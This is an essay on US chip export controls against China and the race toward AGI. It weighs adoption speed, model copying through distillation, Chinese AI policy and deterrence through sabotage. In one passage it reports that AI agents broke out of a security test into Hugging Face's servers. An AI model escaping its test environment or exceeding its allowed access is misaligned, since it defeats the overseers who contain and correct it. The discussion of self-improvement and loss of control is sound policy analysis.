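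When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while other people saw a modest improvement. Two older standards for AGI are of little use to a government, because a machine could meet both without changing the balance of power. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test that involves making coffee in a stranger's home.

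An export rule needs a threshold that somebody can observe. The Bureau of Industry and Security can check in a manufacturer's brochure whether a chip reaches the performance threshold of 4,800. It has no comparable way to check for AGI, and the companies that know most about their own models stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer. Microsoft and OpenAI have already run into this problem. Their agreement let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. According to *Why there is no AGI*, by the newsletter writer natlikethat, the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. The date is arbitrary, but both companies will know when it has passed.

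Officials also can't use a vague threshold to decide when restrictions should end. If AGI hasn't arrived after ten years, supporters of the restrictions can say that it might arrive the next year. If an American company announces that it has built AGI, some officials could argue that the race is over and chip sales can resume, while others could argue that the restrictions matter even more, because China must not follow or because superintelligence comes next.

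But AGI could still give a country large advantages even if no one can say exactly when it arrived. Britain's industrialization had no exact date, yet by 1850 its factories gave it advantages that most countries lacked. An official could reasonably want to stay ahead in AI for the same reason, without expecting a clear moment when the lead starts to matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improving AI is possible, that it might have some sudden effects, and that governments should have early warning systems for it. Since it could come before or after AGI, an official who took this advice would track how much AI speeds up AI research instead of asking whether AGI had arrived. This speedup can be measured, though Cunningham and colleagues have shown how uncertain the measurements still are.

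### How long would AGI take to change an economy?

Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains why they expect AI's effects to be slow. They treat inventing a better model, developing products that use it and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity, for example, had little visible effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more autonomy.

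Early figures for generative AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, which did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect infections that doctors haven't yet noticed.

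If AI takes decades to spread through an economy, they argue, being a few months ahead matters little. How well a country adopts AI matters far more. Take two imaginary countries. One gets AGI first and adopts it at a steady pace over 30 years. The other gets it six months later but needs only 20 years. After t years, the shares of the economy that have adopted it are:

first country = t ÷ 30

second country = (t − 0.5) ÷ 20

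Both countries' shares reach 5 per cent after 18 months. After ten years, the second country's share is 47.5 per cent and the first country's is 33.3 per cent.

The conclusion changes if adoption is ten times faster, taking three years in one country and two in the other. The second country still catches up after 18 months, but by then both economies are halfway through adoption. When the second country gets AGI, at the six-month mark, the first has already reached 17 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent in the slow case. People who expect AGI soon often expect faster adoption too, because a system that can do a programmer's or a consultant's job could help companies to reorganise themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of this, and the history of electricity supports their view, although electricity could not help people redesign their factories as AGI might.

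The argument about slow adoption also barely covers war. *AGI is not a milestone* explicitly excludes military AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They also call the chip restrictions a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree.

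That description seems generous by their own standards. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who didn't cause them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The October 2022 controls cut off every Chinese company because of what some of them might do, and took effect before the public could comment. But Congress had given the bureau its powers, and governments have long restricted exports of military value.

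### What happened in earlier industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has used history to argue that widespread adoption of new technologies is important. In a podcast interview with ECIPE, a Brussels research institute, he described the usual explanation of how technology makes countries powerful, in which each rising power dominates a new industry, as Britain did with cotton textiles and Germany with chemicals. Ding found that the spread of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, explained more. Many industries can use these technologies, but they raise productivity only after a long period of adjustment. He compared the two explanations in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, using Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to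 America in the late twentieth century.

In the American case, the key technology was machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Ding told HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, that Britain, France and Germany were stronger scientific powers at the time and developed sophisticated machine tools, but American manufacturers were more successful at using them across many industries. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty, but they concentrated on theory and had little contact with industry. In Ding's account, a country that wants to benefit from a general-purpose technology needs many people who can apply it, even if the best inventors live elsewhere.

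Japan's experience shows that a country can dominate important industries without becoming the leading economic power. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economic power. Japan dominated several of those markets for a time but never overtook the United States.

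Three cases spread over two centuries can't prove a general rule, and AI differs from machine tools because a company can't adopt it widely without chips to run it on. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that tighter American restrictions would widen the gap in AI adoption between the two countries in the short term. So an official could agree with Ding that adoption decides who becomes powerful and still want to restrict chips, since the restrictions slow adoption too. That argument doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI, but it makes the policy harder to defend as a narrow security measure, because slowing adoption means targeting ordinary Chinese businesses too.

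### Buchanan's tanks

Ben Buchanan, who helped design the October 2022 controls, accepts much of the argument about adoption. He told ChinaTalk that Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War but didn't really know what to do with it, and that Germany had worked out how to use it by the start of the Second. In 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany, but it spread many of them among infantry units, while Germany grouped its own into divisions with radios and air support. Buchanan is "deathly afraid" that American companies will invent the most powerful AI and other countries will learn to fight with it first.

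Buchanan divides the AI competition with China into making the best models, winning users around the world, and using the models for national security. He thinks compute helps most with making the models. He wants a modern equivalent of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built America's nuclear-powered navy, to push AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he draws a comparison with factories, which owners had to redesign for engines and electricity. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, takes a similar position. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre count at least five races with China and say that being first to the frontier is not enough.

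Buchanan said he would never advise a country to stake its entire future on superintelligence, but he wouldn't advise one to give up first place in AI either. He considers the chip restrictions necessary but far from sufficient. This position is sensible, but it means much of the policy's value depends on military reforms that the Commerce Department can't carry out.

The history of the tank also supports the other side a little. By 1918 Britain and France had built thousands of tanks, while Germany had built only about 20 of its own design. Allied tanks helped to break the German lines that year, although the early lead was no help to Britain and France by 1940.

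### How quickly do rivals copy?

Estimates of the gap between the best AI models and those behind them run from about three months to more than a year. Epoch AI found in late 2024 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using its Capabilities Index, it put the average gap at about three months. On the same index, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind.

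The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, since American companies also release open models. All of these estimates depend on public tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Epoch AI's estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that a company has built but kept private. A score that averages many skills doesn't measure how far behind a model is at one of them, such as hacking. A lag in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run.

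Compute alone would predict a longer lag. With the 16-fold gap in training compute that the Institute for Progress reports, and algorithms that cut the compute needed to a third each year, Chinese developers who had no other help would match today's American models after:

lag = log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

The Institute for Progress observes a lag of only six and a half months. The lag may be this short because China has concentrated its chips in a few laboratories, or because the 16-fold gap is too recent to show up fully in the models. Copying is probably also part of the reason.

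One way to copy a stronger model is distillation, which requires the model's answers to a huge number of questions but not its weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not stand out from ordinary heavy use. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the companies' models.

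Anthropic wants the government to disrupt distillation as well as tighten chip restrictions. AEI's *Our AI Race with China* reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, urged a House committee to create a task force against distillation. If Anthropic and Mahmood are right that distillation matters, a good part of the American lead depends on who can use American models, which chip restrictions don't control.

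A rival can't distill a model it can't query, so it can't copy one that the developer hasn't released. It also needs enough compute to train and run the copy. Chris McGuire, who expects the chip shortage to hurt China more over time, adds that copying may become harder if American companies release their best models to fewer people. In that case, lags over the next few years may be longer than the recent ones.

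But people also spread ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could keep secrets among the hundreds of thousands of specialists who work on AI, mostly in private companies. The United States kept its monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years, even though governments guarded that technology much more tightly. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes this comparison and concludes that Chinese laboratories are probably well placed to follow closely unless superintelligence is immediately decisive.

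### Mallaby's "singularity delusion"

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to support the chip restrictions. In January 2023 he wrote in The Washington Post that they might keep frontier AI out of China and give the United States a big lead. By 2026 he had changed his mind. He told The Wire China that the restrictions had slowed China a bit but left it only six months behind.

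Mallaby and his colleague Sebastian Elbaum use "singularity delusion" to mean the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. On this view, once a model can write all the code for its successor, progress at the frontier "goes vertical" and nobody else can catch up. In a summer 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby says the belief is particularly strong at Anthropic.

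His main objection is that many people have to agree before a brilliant model on a company's own servers can change anything. A business has to decide whether to let the model see its customers' data, whether the customers must consent, and who pays if something goes wrong. Armies and ministries face similar questions. Someone also has to build the data centres and power plants to run the model for a whole economy. He doesn't believe that a sufficiently intelligent model will solve these problems for its users. But he isn't sceptical about the technology itself, and says in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that the frontier is accelerating "really, really fast".

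Mallaby's argument about friction is persuasive for banks and ministries, but less so for an AI laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one. Such a laboratory has no customers to win over, and its engineers already rely on AI. It still needs chips and electricity, but the United States has more of both. The claim that Mallaby calls a delusion is mainly about what happens inside such a laboratory.

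Mallaby's warnings about hacking also fit poorly with his argument. In the same podcast, he says that Claude Mythos could "bring down modern capitalism" if it got loose, and that China will have a model of that level fairly soon. A model that could do so much damage before most companies had adopted it would give its first owner a real, if temporary, advantage. Mallaby instead concludes that keeping such models away from criminals matters more than staying ahead of China. He would not give up the chip restrictions unilaterally, but he would trade some of them for China's help.

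### Could self-improvement outrun copying?

Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, took the opposite view in April 2026, when he testified to the House committee on China that the first country to reach self-improving AI would have a "compounding advantage that may never be closed". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious, and says that self-improving AI isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

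The first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage only if copying became much less effective. If a follower stays seven months behind, the gap in capability can widen while progress accelerates, but the follower still reaches every stage seven months late. If the leader then hits a limit, such as a shortage of electricity or useful experiments, the follower reaches the same limit seven months later and the gap closes. For the gap never to close, either progress must never slow or the follower must keep falling further behind in time.

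The follower could fall further behind if it lacked the compute to repeat what the leader had done. The China specialist Kyle Chan testified at the same hearing that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. If secrecy also prevented the follower from distilling the leader's models, the leader's AI might for some time improve itself faster than the follower could copy it.

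AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one country could pull far ahead only through a breakthrough it could defend, and finds little sign of one in recent progress. That is a fair reading of the record so far, but the record isn't strong evidence about self-improving AI, because every measured lag comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

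### What a short lead could still be worth

Even a temporary lead can be valuable. An intelligence agency that hacks into a rival's systems during a lead of a few months may keep some of that access after the rival catches up. Defenders can gain something more durable, because if they use the leading model to find and repair a flaw in a power company's software, the flaw stays repaired when everyone else gets a similar model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for this purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies have few people who can find and fix flaws even with good tools.

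It is harder to see how a short lead would upset nuclear deterrence. The leading country would have to find nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons, or disable the systems that launch them, and be confident enough of success to risk being wrong. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities more widely available.

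Since Mythos arrived, some of Biden's former officials have based their case for an American lead on what models can already do. According to the NonZero Newsletter, Buchanan said discussion of Mythos had reaffirmed the importance of building a lead. McGuire wrote in the Financial Times that the consequences of losing the AI arms race were "no longer theoretical". Current capabilities are a stronger basis for policy than a forecast of AGI, because a government can test whether a model finds and exploits unknown software flaws on its own.

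### Restrictions tied to particular capabilities

A government could therefore drop AGI as a threshold and name the capabilities that worry it, such as autonomous hacking, substantial help with biological weapons, and a set amount of acceleration in AI research. It could publish a test for each. If a model passed, the government would limit who could use it or obtain its weights. The government could also say in advance when the limits would end. For example, they might end when an open model anywhere passed the same test, because they would then no longer keep the capability from anyone.

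The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows the risk of acting on a capability without such a test. Officials cut off all of the company's foreign users, and a published test would at least have required them to compare Fable 5 with other public models first.

This approach suits models better than chips. The same chip can train a model that hacks power grids or one that reads X-rays, so limiting chips can't block only the dangerous uses. McGuire also estimates that ending chip exports takes a few years to have an effect, so a government that waited for a model to pass the hacking test would be too late to keep the chips from a rival. Officials who restrict chips therefore have to act on a forecast, even if it is about hacking and not AGI.

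Better algorithms also weaken the restrictions over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a hacking model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 3,700 in three years (100,000 ÷ 3³). Smugglers could supply that many. A chip restriction aimed at one capability can therefore delay it for a few years at most, and the government would have to use that time to repair the software the model could attack.

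## Is China pursuing the same goal, and do the restrictions make the rivalry more dangerous?

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese government has mostly wanted AI to make factories, hospitals and public offices work better. Critics of the restrictions argue that American officials are in a race that Beijing hasn't joined, and that they may persuade it to pursue AGI too.

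### What the Chinese government wants from AI

Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy, not to achieve AGI. He pointed to the government's 2017 AI plan and its more recent "AI Plus" initiative, both of which promote AI in manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services.

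AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The government did promise in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that commits it to very little. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean a tool that works in many industries.

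In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published by a Communist Party journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) describes AI as a new "production tool" with no will of its own. He admits that China still depends on foreign high-end training chips, but he hopes that outside pressure will push it away from the Western habit of piling up computing power and towards methods that suit its huge industrial base. That base is already automating quickly. Froman reports in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories.

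Some Americans suspect that China's emphasis on AI adoption is a cover for an AGI programme. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that they wonder whether one is "hidden in the mountains somewhere" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He thinks it fell behind because it lacked compute, not because it chose a different goal.

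Beijing's decisions about chips are better evidence of its goals than its publications, because those decisions require it to give something up. Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state AGI programme would need. In 2026 Beijing also left about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, equal to about 13 per cent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China had that year. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would win, would probably have let them in.

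Remler still has a point about compute, since Chan also lists scarce chips and capital among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and adoption. If a shortage helped shape China's aims, those aims could change when it ends, so current policy is a better guide to the next few years than to the 2030s.

### What Chinese companies are building

Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. On 17 September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a road map to self-improving AI. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a republished South China Morning Post report, the road map begins with an AI system carrying out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. Later the system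 chooses how to improve itself, then works out what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI.

The researchers count an improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to the system's successors, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer wouldn't qualify. They expect the path to be clearer in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery, and they give no dates.

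Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. In a July letter to staff about the company's next two years, summarised in 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), he wanted to concentrate resources on long tasks, teams of AI agents that manage themselves, "full self-training" and safety. In September Z.ai said it would spend about 60 per cent of a $5 billion fundraising round, or about $3 billion, on its next models and its self-training system. Chan puts Microsoft's AI investment in 2025 at $80 billion, or roughly $3 billion every two weeks.

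Some leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, although China's published state policy is not. American officials can reasonably worry about these companies even if Beijing has no AGI programme, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A company that built AGI would find it hard to keep it from the state. However, it would have to build it with a small fraction of its American competitors' money and chips.

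### Beijing's warnings in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, Chinese officials and party writers paid more attention to the danger of losing control of AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (2026) treated the incident as a sign that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong Yan blamed American neglect of safety and rejected any suggestion that countries should refuse to develop AI.

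*Qiushi* went further in November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and it may reflect only the journal's view. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

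Other official views had not changed much. In late November, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, in the state-run Global Times, credited AI Plus for China's progress and mocked American alarm. In December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said development should come first. He wanted to restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

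These statements are new evidence that people close to power in Beijing take self-improving AI seriously, but not that Beijing thinks the first country to build it wins. If Chinese leaders do come to expect an intelligence explosion, they might restrain their laboratories or decide they can't let the United States reach one alone.

### How American companies promoted the race

According to Transformer, American technology companies have been telling Washington about a race with China since at least 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials that Beijing had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition in the United States would put American companies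 behind Chinese ones.

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the new president with the message "America Must Win the AI War." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests before release said it would let China take the lead.

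Companies used the same story to support opposite policies on chips. Anthropic wanted to restrict sales to China, while Nvidia said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", so lobbying explains the popularity of race talk better than it explains the restrictions. A claim can also be true even if a company profits from it. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET.

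Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who worked with Transformer's writer on the history, calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", the subject of his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He fears that belief in the race could be self-fulfilling, because a government that thinks its rival is racing will start to race too, and the rival will then see a real threat.

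The evidence supports him on Beijing's priorities but is weaker on whether American talk has changed them. Four years after the October 2022 controls, the Chinese government was still putting AI adoption first. The clearest change was in chips. Chan says the measures against Huawei and the later controls led Chinese policymakers to prioritise a self-sufficient semiconductor supply chain, an effort he compares to the Manhattan Project. A country preparing to race for AGI would want its own chip industry, but so would one that didn't want to depend on American suppliers.

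### Triolo's account of the costs

Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy who traced the controls to compute governance, argues in The Cairo Review that both countries are losing. He says the restrictions have cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars, which will leave them less to spend on research over the next decade. He doesn't show how he reached this total. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion when it needed a licence for the H20 chip, and even $200 billion would be about 36 times that amount.

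His point about retaliation has held up better. In October 2025 China claimed authority over foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese heavy rare earths. Froman and a colleague compare this rule to America's foreign direct product rule. Beijing suspended the rule the next month as part of a truce, but had already shown that it could copy the American method.

Triolo also says that officials who fear what China might do with AGI rarely consider the benefits that could be lost, such as what advanced AI could do for Chinese patients or for research on climate change. He thinks the restrictions also block an international system for AI safety, which can't work without China.

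The history of the talks partly supports him. In 2024 a large American delegation travelled to Geneva to discuss AI risk. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

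Yet six months later, with the restrictions still in place, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed AI again in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both. So the restrictions made talks harder but didn't prevent them, and fear of a dangerous model may have done more to revive the talks than any concession on chips.

### What happens if both sides think the winner takes everything

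An example with invented figures shows why the belief could be dangerous even if neither country wants a disaster. Suppose two evenly matched countries are about to build superintelligence, and each can test its system for three months or skip the tests. The first system finished has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing if it was tested, and a 20 per cent chance if it wasn't. If only one country skips the tests, it will finish first. Otherwise, the two are equally likely to finish first.

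The prize is worth 100. The table gives one country's expected share if the winner takes all of it, and if the winner takes 55 and the loser 45.

| Choices | Winner takes 100, loser 0 | Winner takes 55, loser 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |
| This country skips, rival tests | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.80 × 55 = 44 |
| This country tests, rival skips | 0.80 × 0 = 0 | 0.80 × 45 = 36 |
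| Both skip | 0.80 × 50 = 40 | 0.80 × 50 = 40 |

If the winner takes everything, a country does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip, and each can expect 40 instead of the 47.5 it could expect if both tested. If the winner takes only 55, a country does better by testing as long as its rival tests too. An agreement to test could then last, but only if each side could check that the other was complying, because a country that tests while its rival skips gets 36, compared with 40 if it also skips.

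An essay from the Lowy Institute calls the dangerous case the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Each then has a reason to launch an unfinished system. The harm comes from their belief that the winner would gain a large advantage, and they would behave the same way even if that belief were wrong.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

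A country too far behind to win by skipping tests can instead damage the leader's project. In "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the commission that recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, and Wang had published his "AI War" advertisement two months earlier.

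They called their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project. They might start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs with cyber attacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Since each government would know this, none would try. The three proposed that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

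Using the same invented figures, suppose the leader is six months ahead. It can test for three months and still finish first, so the follower gets nothing if the winner takes all. Sabotage would make the race even again, but with a 30 per cent chance of a war that leaves both sides with nothing. The follower's expected share from sabotage is 0.70 × 47.5 ≈ 33, so it attacks. If the loser instead gets 45, the follower can expect 0.95 × 45 ≈ 43 without sabotage, so it does not attack the data centres.

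*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, makes a similar point about China. Beijing would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States had superintelligence and no one else had anything close. Arriving a week late wouldn't matter if Chinese systems were almost as good, because the loss of power would depend on the size of the gap. The chip restrictions are meant to widen that gap, so they would give Beijing a stronger motive for sabotage if it came to believe that the winner takes everything.

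Deterrence of this kind also requires that everyone can see when a line has been crossed. Nathan Labenz told Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution that he was not convinced the proposal would be stable. Satellites can photograph missile silos, he said, but nobody outside a data centre knows what is happening inside. A government might attack a cluster that was training a medical model, or miss an AI that was improving itself on chips its laboratory had owned for years. Sabotage may also do only temporary damage, because a developer can keep spare copies of a model's weights.

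Triolo thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. As companies approach something that might count as AGI, either government could consider a pre-emptive attack without knowing how far the other has got. He is particularly worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American laboratories depend on. If Beijing thought those laboratories were close to AGI, it might move against the island when it otherwise wouldn't.

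Sullivan recommends "managed competition" rather than a framework borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Both countries would compete hard, assume that neither will win for good, and keep talking so that a mistake doesn't turn into a war. He is reluctant to have either side declare whether it seeks dominance. That may suit an uncertain period, but it leaves each government to guess at the other's intentions.

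### The oil embargo on Japan

Labenz asked Sullivan whether China, cut off from chips that people call the new oil, might come to feel as Japan did in 1941. That summer the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which came from American suppliers. Japan had perhaps two years of reserves. Its leaders concluded that they had to seize oil fields in South-East Asia before the reserves ran out, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

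Sullivan gave several reasons to doubt it. The restrictions cover only the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them, so he considers them much narrower than an oil embargo. He had seen no evidence that Beijing felt it must go to war over them. Chinese leaders complain of containment, but he thinks they also believe that their own chips will make the restrictions futile. And China restricts its own exports, yet nobody claims that this will force the United States to attack.

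He also noticed that people who compare the restrictions to the embargo tend to say the restrictions don't work. The two views are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a restriction can hurt for five years and then lose its effect, and a government may go to war over a danger it has overestimated.

The better reason to doubt the comparison is that Japan grew weaker every month as it burned its oil, which gave it a reason to strike early, while China's chip factories are improving, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. In late November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute tied to China's intelligence services, accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he recommended less dependence on foreign technology, reserves of strategic materials and more research. He also urged leaders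 to prepare for the worst, but his proposals suit a country that expects to have time.

A belief that AGI is near would remove that reason for patience. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would have decisive AI by 2028, better factories in 2032 would come too late, and China would face a deadline much like Japan's. The comparison is weak today largely because Beijing doesn't seem to share the forecast that some American officials used to justify the restrictions.

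### Would a larger lead leave room for caution?

Supporters can reply that the restrictions make the race safer. In the invented example, the country with a six-month lead could expect 95 points if it ran its tests and 80 if it didn't, so it had reason to run them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this argument in "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should therefore keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room".

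For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, yet she finds that Americans keep describing China as about to catch up. They cite its engineers, electricity or data, but she thinks none of these would change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't use it for AI without chips. If fear determines how large a lead Americans want, the United States may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Some ways to extend the lead, such as using AI to speed up AI research, also bring forward the danger that slowing down is meant to address.

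Alexandr Wang's position shows how quickly opinions can change. By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he warned humanity might lose control of self-improving AI. He urged the industry to leave its "default path". But the companies he was addressing still had a commercial reason to be first, and a national lead over China does not slow competition between Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

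The two views lead to different predictions, which outsiders can partly check:

| What to watch | If the restrictions feed the race | If a larger lead allows caution |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese policy | Beijing pools compute in a few laboratories and makes AGI a national goal after the US tightens its rules | Beijing's aims depend little on the restrictions |
| American laboratories | They use a longer lead to go faster | They spend part of a longer lead on testing and delay |
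| Talks on AI risk | They go better when the US relaxes its rules | They can progress while the rules stay strict |
| Sabotage | Attacks on data centres increase as the gap grows | Spying continues, but attacks on training runs stay rare |

So far, Chinese policy and the talks fit the case for the restrictions better. Beijing hasn't made AGI a national goal, and it reached an agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons while his restrictions were strict. US behaviour fits the critics' case better. The United States had about 16 times China's compute for training and a lead of roughly half a year, which gave it more room for caution than most countries in a race would have. Trump still rejected a slowdown, arguing that America might lose its lead. Supporters of the restrictions could strengthen their argument by naming a lead, in months or in compute, at which they would accept slower development,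 and then keeping to it.
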